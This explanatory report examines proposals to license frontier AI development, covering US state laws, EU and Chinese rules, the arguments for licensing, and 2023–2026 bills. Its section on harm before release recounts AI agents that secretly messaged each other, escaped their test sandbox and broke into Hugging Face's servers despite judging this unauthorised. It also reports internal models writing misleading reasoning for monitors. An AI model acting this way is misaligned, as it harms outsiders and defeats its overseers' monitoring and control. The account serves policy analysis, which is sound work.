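# Licensing frontier AI development in registered, government-regulated laboratories

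## Frontier AI development and the rules that apply to it now

Licensing of frontier AI development is a proposed form of regulation that would require an organisation to get a government's permission before building the most capable AI systems. A regulator would register the laboratories, meaning the organisations or sites, that may do this work. It would set standards for how they train, test and guard their models, and it could revoke a laboratory's permission for breaking them. Lawmakers, researchers and campaigners have proposed versions of this since 2023, mostly for the United States, but no American statute has adopted one. California, New York and Illinois have laws about frontier AI that require companies to publish, register, report and (in Illinois, from 2028) undergo audits, but companies still decide whether to train or release a model.

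A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Frontier models include the systems behind the leading chatbots and coding agents, and their unreleased successors.

### From training run to release

A frontier model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called the model weights. The weights start out random. In a training run, the company's computers feed the network text, code and images and have it predict what comes next. They compare each prediction with the real continuation and shift each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of repetitions, the weights encode nearly all of the model's abilities. A training run uses tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

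After this stage, the model predicts text well but follows instructions badly, so the company trains it further with feedback. People or other models grade its answers, or a program checks whether its code runs and its sums are correct, and the training adjusts the weights to make answers that scored well more likely. Testing overlaps with this training. Some tests are capability evaluations, which check whether the model can do something dangerous, such as help make a weapon or break into computers. Others check whether its safeguards hold when somebody tries to get round them.

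Staff often start using the model before anyone outside the company can. During this internal deployment, the model writes the company's code, runs its experiments, and perhaps helps to build the next model. Internal deployment can last for months and may never lead to a release, so a rule that applies only from release does not cover it.

When a company releases a model, it usually keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, so it can still watch for misuse, add filters or switch the service off. Some developers publish the weights instead. Anyone with a copy can then run the model and often remove its safeguards with a little more training, and nobody can recall the copies. The same is true if the weights are stolen, so securing a laboratory largely means protecting one set of files.

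Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb for the main stage of training is six operations per weight per token (a word or piece of a word). A model with one trillion weights, all used for every token, and 17 trillion tokens of data would therefore need about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or roughly 10^26 operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 30,000 chips would take a little over three months. Lawmakers like the measure because a company has to book the chips in advance, so it knows approximately how much compute it will use before training starts. Compute measures the size of the training run, and the model's capability can only be inferred from it.

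### Six tools, one training run

Suppose a company with annual revenue of $2 billion plans to start a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations in March 2027. A government that wants some control over the run can use one or more of six tools.

Disclosure rules require the company to publish information, such as its safety plan or test results. Nobody has to review the plan before training starts. Officials can penalize the company for a false statement or a missing document, but they cannot stop the training run.

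Registration requires a company to give an authority its name and address, the names of its owners, and a contact person. The authority must accept any complete form, whatever it thinks of the applicant, and can penalise a company that operates without filing one.

Under a notification rule, the company would have to tell the authority when it is about to start a particular training run, when the run has passed a certain size, or when something has gone wrong. Officials could then ask questions and use whatever other powers they hold, but the notice by itself would not delay the run.

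In an audit, an outside examiner reads the company's records, talks to its staff and reports on whether it did what it had promised or what the law required. A bad report can embarrass the company and may lead to a fine, but training continues in the meantime.

A licence reverses the default, so the company may not begin in March unless the authority has approved it. Training without a licence is an offence, however careful the company was. The authority can refuse a licence, attach conditions such as a security standard for the data centre or a cap on the size of the run, and suspend or withdraw the licence later. A licence belongs to the company or the site, so a single one might cover many models.

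Approval regulation applies to individual models. A model would have to pass official review at one or more stages, such as before training, internal deployment or release, and the authority could hold it at any of them while the company continued other work. A scheme can require both a licence to operate the laboratory and approval for each large model the laboratory makes.

Regulatory tools differ in whether a company must wait for officials to decide and whether they can refuse. The names used in statutes are a poor guide to these differences. A "registration" that officials may refuse is a licence, and a "filing" that they may reject before launch works as an approval.

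### California, New York and Illinois

Three state laws specifically govern frontier developers, and they share most of their wording. California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendment became law in March 2026 and brought New York close to California's model, according to *The new frontier*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Dunne (2026), writing for George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, thought the three laws looked like a deliberately coordinated set, with California contributing transparency, New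 York contributing incident reporting and an oversight office, and Illinois contributing the audit.

All three cover general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting operations from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The company in the example exceeds both thresholds. If the March run is its first of that size, however, the company legally becomes a frontier developer only when training starts.

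The terms in the table come from the statutes: *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), as copied in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation; the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
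| Registration (large developers) | None | Required; renewal every two years | Required; renewal every year |
| Published safety framework (large developers) | Yes | Yes, "in detail" | Yes, from 2028 |
| Report of a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Report where death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit (large developers) | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
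| Maximum fine (large developers) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Penalty for not registering | None | $1,000 a day | $1,000 a day |

The main obligation is for large developers to write a frontier AI framework explaining how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what they do to prevent one, how they protect unreleased weights, and how they handle the risks of using the model in-house. The statutes define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to in one of three ways: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear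 weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

Within that definition, the company chooses its own danger thresholds and safeguards without needing an official's approval. It must comply with the framework once it is published, and can be fined for a breach. But it may rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could probably weaken a promise it found inconvenient without breaking the law, though this would do some harm to its reputation.

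Developers must publish a second document, the transparency report, when they release a model. In it, a large developer must summarize its risk assessments and any outside testing. The report is due "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so it may be published at the same time as the model. "Deploy" means making the model available to third parties, so internal use requires no transparency report. Instead, large developers must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.

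All three statutes require developers to report critical safety incidents, but they count the theft of model weights as one only where it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights and nobody got hurt, the developer would apparently not have to report it under that heading, although this is the event that most people worried about laboratory security have in mind. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get round its monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, so long as this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Incident reports are exempt from public-records law in all three states, but the public will get anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

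If the company with the March run operates in all three states and has trained a frontier model before, it would comply roughly as follows. It files with New York and Illinois by 1 January and has its framework online for California and New York. It can start training whenever it likes, and none of the statutes requires it to disclose that the run is planned or under way. If it uses the finished model in-house through the summer, it submits its quarterly summaries. It publishes the transparency report on the day of release. In 2028, as Illinois law requires, an auditor with no financial interest in the company and a right to see unredacted documents checks whether it has kept to the framework and reporting rules, but does not rule on whether the model is safe.

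### How close this comes to a licence

New York's RAISE Act creates a registration requirement, although one clause resembles a licensing law. No large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure statement on file and its share of the oversight office's costs paid. Illinois copied the clause. The statement covers only names, addresses, major owners and contact people, plus whatever else the office asks for in its form. Neither Act gives officials grounds to reject a complete statement or the power to suspend one. A company that never filed would owe $365,000 for a full year in either state, plus the unpaid fees. For a firm with $2 billion in revenue, the $365,000 would be only about 0.02 per cent of revenue.

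The larger fines are modest too. One million dollars is 0.2 per cent of the revenue at which a company first counts as large. The clauses that impose these fines apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer must report incidents and publish a short transparency report, but these clauses set no fine for failing to do so.

New York is still building the office that will run its system. The state announced the office's first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Registration opened on 10 November (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026), and a week later the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul has said that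 the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026). The RAISE Act lets the office write rules to implement its provisions and add reporting or publication duties, so a compulsory kill switch would probably need a new statute.

Supporters of these laws would see the missing veto as deliberate. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an evidence dilemma in which regulating early may lock in rules that do not work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 responds by letting companies, which hold most of the expertise, design their own precautions and by making them show their evidence, which later laws can draw on. But the California law provides little verification. It requires no audit and gives no agency the power to inspect companies, relying instead on the attorney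 general's power to sue and on protection for employees who report dangers. Illinois's audit will fill part of that gap from 2028.

Legislators have tried to pass stricter rules. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), but negotiations with the governor removed the ban. Even that ban would have been weaker than a licence requirement, because the company would have judged for itself whether its model was too dangerous, and the state could have challenged that judgment afterwards.

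The United States has no federal frontier AI statute, and so no federal licence. The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Toward a Federal Framework* finds regulators converging on published safety frameworks while the federal government actively opposes states' attempts to regulate. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three state laws already work as a national standard because few developers would build a separate product for each state. Congress could override those laws, and Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills across the two chambers by September. A Senate draft from that month would place a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, and would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026),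 in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The blocking power would amount to an approval requirement if companies had to wait for a decision before releasing a model.

### Two foreign contrasts

Unlike the American laws, the European Union's AI Act requires companies to notify regulators of large models. Since August 2025, a company whose general-purpose model passes 10^25 operations in training, a tenth of the American figure, has had to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. If the example company meant to sell its model in Europe, it would therefore have to notify the Commission around the time it settled its plans, but it would not have to wait for a reply. The Commission can later demand that a company restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

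China regulates generative AI when it is released to the public. Its interim measures, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public that could shape opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes any general chatbot. The provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials test the model, largely for politically forbidden output, and the service can open to the public only after the filing has gone through, which makes it an approval in the terms used here. Under these measures, a Chinese company may train a model of any size and use it in-house without filing anything.

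## The argument for requiring permission before development

None of the three state laws lets officials refuse a company permission to do anything. A government that wanted this power would have to decide when to use it. Under a release licence, a company could train any model but would need permission before letting outsiders use it. Under a development licence, it would need permission before starting training.

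In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues distinguished a licence to release a model from a licence to develop one. The group included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They compared a release licence to drug regulation, under which a company may sell a medicine only after proper testing, and doubted that it would be enough for models capable of large-scale harm. A release licence would not cover theft or internal deployment before release, or a model that a company never offered to the public but used to produce intellectual property for sale.

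A development licence could require a company to protect its model weights from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess risks before each new training run. The group did not call for licensing straight away. They thought it made sense only for the riskiest work where other rules looked inadequate, and that it might overburden developers in 2023.

Smith (2024), a policy analyst at the research organisation RAND, divided the process further in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*. Smith imagined Microsoft holding a licence for a data centre, OpenAI holding another to train a model there, and OpenAI then applying for a third to release it. Smith also described a hybrid, a release licence that a company could get only if it had trained the model safely and securely. The hybrid would let companies start training without waiting for approval, but regulators would not check how a company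 had trained a model if it never applied to release it.

The argument for a development licence has five premises:

1. Frontier models could cause harm on a very large scale.
2. Some of that harm can happen before release, through theft, accidents in testing or internal deployment.
3. Liability and penalties after the event neither deter nor repair such harm.
4. Companies' own commitments are not enough.
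5. A regulator can tell acceptable development from unacceptable.

### Harm on a very large scale

Anderljung and colleagues worried about models that could help a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, carry out catastrophic cyberattacks or evade human control. They did not think any model in use in 2023 had reached that level, but at least one developer now says its model has done so in hacking. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

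Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to basing policy on estimates of the chance of a catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that these estimates are personal judgments, because forecasters have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model to calculate from. The estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

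*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, replies that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years and will then exceed any present estimate of its limits. This is also a forecast, so the same complaint applies to it. But the premise is only that such harm is possible, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede much of this. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that attackers can use AI without waiting for slow organisations to adopt it, and that poorly defended hospitals, schools and power grids will be at real risk. They disagree with supporters of licensing mainly about the remedy. The possibility of disaster is a good reason for officials to find out who is training which models, but a weaker reason to stop anyone from training them, since licensing is sure to have drawbacks and the harm may never happen.

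### Harm before release

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. An agent is a model that carries out a multi-step task on a computer by itself. OpenAI gives its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

The model mainly responsible was one OpenAI had built for internal research and did not intend to release. Its agents were supposed to work separately and, in many of the exercises, without internet access. During training in May, they found a way to leave one another messages in a shared software store, and then to reach the internet through it. One of OpenAI's teams noticed some of this in late May. The staff who rebuilt the store after it crashed in early July did not know about the messages. The rebuild happened to wipe them, and testing resumed.

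In the test, called ExploitGym, a model has to break into software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and agents that got stuck on these began looking for the answers elsewhere. By 8 July they had a new message board. Over the next few days they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. They used these and previously unknown software flaws to get into Hugging Face's servers, and took some private data. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that this was probably unauthorised but carried on, while others refused to take part. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in.

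A release licence would never have applied to this model, but a development licence might have helped, depending on its conditions. OpenAI already used automated monitors to read its agents' reasoning in many training runs and in most of its in-house coding work, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the instructions and controls in its public product can make such attacks more than a hundred times less likely. A licence that required these precautions in every test could well have prevented the attack, though a regulator could have overlooked the tests just as OpenAI did.

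The damage was fairly small. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and no evidence of tampering with the public models. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A victim may not care much about the motive, though, and an agent that breaks into a company while looking for test answers is arguably harder to anticipate than a criminal. Anthropic and Meta also reported similar escapes from their own test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), and the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its cyber tests. These cases show that an unreleased model can harm outsiders. The argument that such harm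 could occur on a very large scale assumes that a more capable model in the same position would do more damage, which seems likely but has not happened.

The evidence on theft is thinner. Anderljung and colleagues report that Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMa model in February 2023, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. This was a leak from a limited release rather than a theft, but it shows how little time a company may have to respond once a copy gets out.

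Internal deployment matters more now that companies keep some of their strongest models to themselves. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) covered an Anthropic report on a model that the company had no plans to release but used "heavily" for coding, agent work and producing data. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

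The article relies on anonymous sources and gives no test results, so it is weak evidence of how dangerous the models are. It is better evidence that companies may keep their most capable models in-house, where a release licence would not cover them. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, likewise calls for safeguards on risky internal uses of advanced models.

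### Why liability might fail

Liability law makes those who wrongfully cause harm pay for it, which gives companies a reason to take care. The government also doesn't have to work out in advance which precautions are worth taking.

In theory, liability works well for a developer that could pay for any harm it caused. Suppose a precaution costs C and lowers the chance of a disaster by d, and the disaster would do damage worth H. The precaution is worthwhile for society if d × H is greater than C, and a company that expects to pay all of H has the same reason to take it. But a company with assets A and insurance cover I can pay at most A + I. If H is greater than that, the company will take the precaution only if d × (A + I) is greater than C, even when its insurance premiums fully reflect the risk.

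Suppose a company with $90 billion in assets and $10 billion in insurance could cause a disaster that would do $1 trillion of damage. A precaution that costs $1 billion and lowers the risk by half a percentage point would save society $5 billion on average. But the company and its insurer could lose at most $100 billion between them, so the precaution would save them only $500 million, less than it costs. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, makes the general point that private incentives to prevent misuse could, at worst, be tiny compared with the risk to the public.

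Liability should therefore deter accidents like the one at Hugging Face, where the developer could easily pay. It deters less as the possible damage grows beyond what the company can pay, and that limit is much lower for a start-up than for a technology giant. Beyond that limit, the company also cannot fully compensate the victims, and no payment helps people who have died.

Insurance narrows the gap only if the insurer can see the company's precautions and charge accordingly. Insurance at a flat price gives the company less reason to be careful. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that motor insurers can set prices from past accidents, while AI catastrophes have no such record. They use the comparison to argue against regulators relying on risk estimates, but it applies equally to relying on insurers to do the regulator's job.

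A victim also has to prove who caused the harm. Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but it was OpenAI that traced the activity to its own agents and notified Hugging Face. If a foreign government stole a model's weights and used them in an attack two years later, the victims might never learn which laboratory the weights came from.

A legislature could strengthen liability by making developers pay whether or not they were careless, raising the fines, or requiring insurance. However, fines above what a company can pay add little deterrence. If the law forbids training without insurance, the insurer's consent becomes a kind of licence, granted by a private company. Criminal penalties for executives are more promising, because the fear of prison does not depend on the company's assets. But prosecutors would normally have to show that a particular person was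 at fault, which would be difficult in the OpenAI case because one team had seen the warning signs and another handled the crash.

Narayanan and Kapoor think liability suits AI better than rules based on advance estimates of risk, though they admit that causes can be hard to prove and that fear of lawsuits may discourage useful work. They are probably right about ordinary harms, but the case for requiring permission in advance rests on the risk of disasters whose damage no developer could pay for.

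### Promises and competition

OpenAI had safeguards that would probably have caught its agents, but it left them off. It admits that the warning signs in May should have led to an earlier response. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also limited the outside review by asking the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which left out the weeks when staff first noticed the problem.

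Competition makes it harder for companies to keep their promises. Fortune (2026) reports that Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Marks also said that employees' worry increased with seniority.

Still, companies have held back when no law required it. After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August, at what the company called significant cost. It had also slowed Astra's release because of the model's hacking ability. These decisions count against the view that companies will always put speed first.

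But each company decided for itself whether its safeguards were enough. In the same month, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By early September, OpenAI was preparing a broad release of Astra, with its strongest hacking abilities limited at first to trusted testers. Both companies may have been right, but no American regulator had the power to overrule them.

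Restraint by these companies also does not bind other developers. Axios reported on safety grades that put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind far ahead of xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding regulation in June 2026 and said that transparency alone was no longer enough, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. Regulation can benefit a market leader, so Amodei's support should count for slightly less, but a rule that binds everyone would at least keep careful companies from falling behind because of their caution.

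None of this requires a licence by itself. A government could turn the promises into legal standards, send inspectors and punish breaches while companies continued to train models.

### Can a regulator tell?

The argument is weakest on how an official would know whether to approve or refuse a training run. Smith, who favours considering licences, wrote in 2024 that the science of evaluating AI was in its infancy and that leading developers still found safety problems after release. Testing has not become easier since. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the monitors.

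Companies may undermine regulation. Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI start-up, told Axios (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026) that laboratories might "game" any benchmark that regulation relied on. Anderljung and colleagues warned that a regulator without enough expertise would know much less than the companies it supervised and could end up serving their interests.

Licensing a laboratory based on how it works is easier to defend than requiring official approval of each model before training, because it asks less of the regulator. Nobody can reliably predict how dangerous a model will be months before it finishes training. But an inspector can check whether monitors run on every test, whether test computers can reach the internet, how many employees can copy the weights, and who has the authority to stop a run. Several of the failures at OpenAI were in areas like these.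 An inspector would still miss some problems. OpenAI had tested the environment that its agents escaped from, but they got out through flaws that nobody had known about.

Some supporters would answer that a company should not start a project if neither it nor the regulator can tell whether the project is safe. This position is coherent, but a regulator who followed it strictly would refuse every large training run, which would turn the licence into a moratorium. A moratorium needs its own defence because it would stop careful laboratories as well as careless ones.

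### The case for resilience instead

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, reject the idea that society's safety depends mainly on controlling a few laboratories. They expect models to improve quickly and highly capable ones to remain widely available, so they want defences spread across society. They consider resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence and say it "must become central".

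In their May essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan suggested that governments could pay for AI-assisted security testing of hospitals, schools and power grids, and reward experts who find flaws in their software. Governments could also guard against biological attacks by improving the screening of orders for synthetic biology products and tracking access to dangerous materials. These measures would help whether the attacker used an American model, a foreign one or none.

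They consider licensing brittle by comparison. The main techniques for building AI are public, rival states can match the leading models within months, and criminals can ignore a licensing law. If a breakthrough made training much cheaper, a country that had relied on licences would have few other defences. They also object in principle that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

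Their essay sets a higher bar for government action that is precautionary, that burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or that bypasses normal lawmaking. A licensing statute would be precautionary, but it would not bypass normal lawmaking if Congress passed it in the usual way. Whether it burdens the wrong people depends on the harm. A developer is not directly responsible when a criminal misuses a model it has released, but it is when its own agents break into another company during a test. The objection is therefore much stronger against licences meant to prevent misuse than against licences meant to prevent accidents in development.

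The Hugging Face case gives some support to both sides. Hugging Face detected the intrusion largely with its own AI, days before OpenAI's alert, as advocates of resilience would hope. But by then the agents had administrator-level access to parts of its systems, and a small hospital would probably have done worse.

Resilience also takes time to build, and its advocates doubt that the American government will act quickly. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, and the May essay acknowledges that restricting access to advanced AI might help in the short run. A licence that delayed dangerous capabilities by a few months would help if hospitals and utilities used those months to prepare, but otherwise it would mostly postpone the problem. Licensing and resilience can coexist, though they compete for money and political attention, and licensing may reduce competition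 or push work abroad.

### What the premises justify

Kapoor and Narayanan support transparency rules, incident reporting and audits, and much of the argument for licensing supports only these measures. If frontier models could do great harm, some of it before release, officials need to know about large training runs and powerful models in internal use. Requiring companies to notify them would meet that need. The state laws do not require notice of a training run, and Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that these laws may be ill-equipped for events like the July break-in. It adds that the European duty to report also has important limits. Companies' promises are unreliable, but that justifies only binding standards and independent audits.

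The argument for licensing depends on two claims. The first is that the prospect of paying for harm afterwards would not make companies careful enough. If it did, there would be no need to make them wait for permission. The second is that officials can tell a well-run laboratory from a badly run one, because otherwise requiring their permission would serve no purpose.

A middle option is to have companies notify the government and let officials order them to stop. Officials could then act before harm occurs, and the process would take less of careful companies' time. The weakness is that officials may not act quickly enough. In July, the agents gained wider access to Hugging Face's systems about four days after rebuilding their message board, and OpenAI did not notice until a week later. A regulator could not have ordered a halt to something the company had not seen. To prevent an accident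 like that, monitoring and isolation have to be in place before the run starts, and a licence lets officials require them at that point. The argument for licensing is strongest for laboratories whose models could do more damage than the company could pay for, and for conditions that an inspector can check.

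## The main licensing proposals from 2023 to 2026

A licensing law has to specify who needs permission, for what act, above what size of model, from which authority and on what conditions, and what happens to those who go ahead without it. American proposals since 2023 differ on all of these points, and one of the best known, a 2025 Senate bill, would probably not license anybody in the strict sense. The proposals also differ in what they attach the permission to, usually a company or a model. Very few would register buildings, despite what the phrase "registered laboratory" suggests.

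### The Senate in 2023

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in May 2023 that Congress should create an agency to license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities. The agency could withdraw licences and would ensure that companies met safety standards. Altman thought a compute threshold would be easiest, but he preferred one based on what a model could do, such as changing people's beliefs or helping to create a new biological agent. A capability threshold is hard to apply before training starts, because companies find out what a model can do mainly by testing it. At the same hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead.

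Jason Matheny, the president of RAND, also asked senators for a licensing regime that year, but he was more concerned with what happens to a model after training. He wanted the government to demand security guarantees before deployment and to be able to stop companies from sharing the largest and most capable models freely around the world. This is closer to a release licence with a security requirement, whereas Altman's agency would have licensed development itself.

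Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led the subcommittee that heard Altman. In September 2023 they published a short framework for a law. It proposed a licensing regime under which companies would have to register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models used for high-risk purposes, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would have to manage its risks, test models before deployment, govern its data and report incidents. The body could audit any company that applied.

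The framework gave no numerical threshold, and its scope was so wide that a small firm selling facial recognition to shops might have needed the same sort of licence as OpenAI. It was a statement of principles, and Congress never passed a law based on it.

Altman also dropped his support, telling another Senate committee in May 2025 that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before companies released powerful models. By September 2026 he was again among the technology leaders asking for more oversight, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Opponents of licensing have long suspected that the leading companies support it when it would hold back their competitors. These changes of position are consistent with that suspicion, but also with a real change of mind about the danger.

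### Two schemes from campaign groups

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a model bill called the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act in April 2024. It would have created a new agency to issue permits for frontier AI. The bill sorted AI systems into tiers of concern by their training compute and test scores. Most developers would have needed no permit, and makers of narrow tools, such as fraud detectors and weather forecasters, could have claimed an exemption on a short form. Developers of "high-concern" systems would have had to get a permit and give the agency evidence of their precautions. The agency could also have tracked advanced chips and ordered a halt in an emergency. Some violations would have been crimes.

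Sorting models into tiers by test scores as well as compute can catch small models that turn out to be dangerous, which compute thresholds alone miss. But the scores come only after training has begun, so a developer could start a run in a low tier and learn halfway through that its model belonged in a higher one. The agency would then have to decide whether to let the run continue after the developer had already spent much of the money.

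ControlAI, a London campaign group, proposed a stricter scheme in *A Narrow Path* in October 2024. The plan aims to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, for 20 years. It would ban some work outright, including AI that improves other AI at machine speed. Much of the rest would require one of three kinds of licence, issued by each country's regulator. Developers would need one to train a large model. Operators of large data centres or cloud services would need another, and would have to keep track of their hardware and know who their customers were. Anyone building an application that extends a licensed model's abilities would need the third.

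The compute licence comes closest to registering a site. It would also let the regulator use the data centre's records to detect large training runs that developers had failed to declare. The application licence would be the hardest to administer, because thousands of companies build on each leading model and many of them give it new tools or connect it to new data every week. A regulator would need a clear test of which changes extend a model's abilities, and small firms would bear much of the cost if that test were vague.

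A bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in December 2024 also covers sites. It defines a "covered data center" as a set of machines in one place with a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a site would complete a run of 10^26 operations in less than 12 days. This threshold would miss some sites capable of frontier training. The 30,000 chips in the earlier example perform about 1.2 × 10^19 useful operations a second, enough to train a model of 10^26 operations in a little over three months. Even if their theoretical maximum were four times that speed, they would fall below the threshold. To catch every such site, a rule would need a lower threshold or would have to count chips over time as well as speed.

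### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a narrower bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). It would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days from enactment to set up a programme to test advanced AI systems. The Department of Energy is well suited to this because its national laboratories include those that design nuclear weapons, and their staff can test a model on classified questions that a private company could not safely ask.

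The bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as the state laws. According to Congress Docket, a website that summarises bills, the department could change the definition by rule only with Congress's approval.

Developers would have to take part in the programme and, on request, give the Secretary any materials needed for it, which could include the system's code, training data, weights and details of its training. The bill defines a developer broadly, as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an advanced system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. The definition includes "taking steps to initiate a training run". The duties would therefore start before there was a model to test, and might also apply to a firm that made large changes to somebody else's published model.

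The prohibition is narrower than the duties. It would bar anyone from deploying an advanced system in interstate or foreign commerce without complying with both duties. Deploying means releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to the system "outside the custody of the developer", which includes publishing the weights but not using the model inside the company. A developer could still be fined for refusing to hand over the weights of a model it used only in-house, if the model counted as being for use in commerce. A model that writes the code of a commercial product probably would, but the company's lawyers could argue otherwise.

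Under this bill, the company from the earlier example could start its run in March 2027 as planned, without waiting for anyone's approval. It would enter the programme while preparing the run and answer the department's requests. When the model was ready, government testers would try to get round its safeguards with techniques at least as good as those of real attackers. Among other things, they would look for signs of what the bill calls scheming, where the system deceives the people who design or operate it. The company would then receive a formal report on the risks and possible safety measures.

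The bill does not require the company to pass the tests. As long as it had cooperated with them, the company could release the model even if the report found that the model could help a terrorist make a biological weapon. The department would recommend containment measures, but these would not be binding. The bill would therefore create compulsory testing and a duty to disclose, but not approval regulation as this report uses the term.

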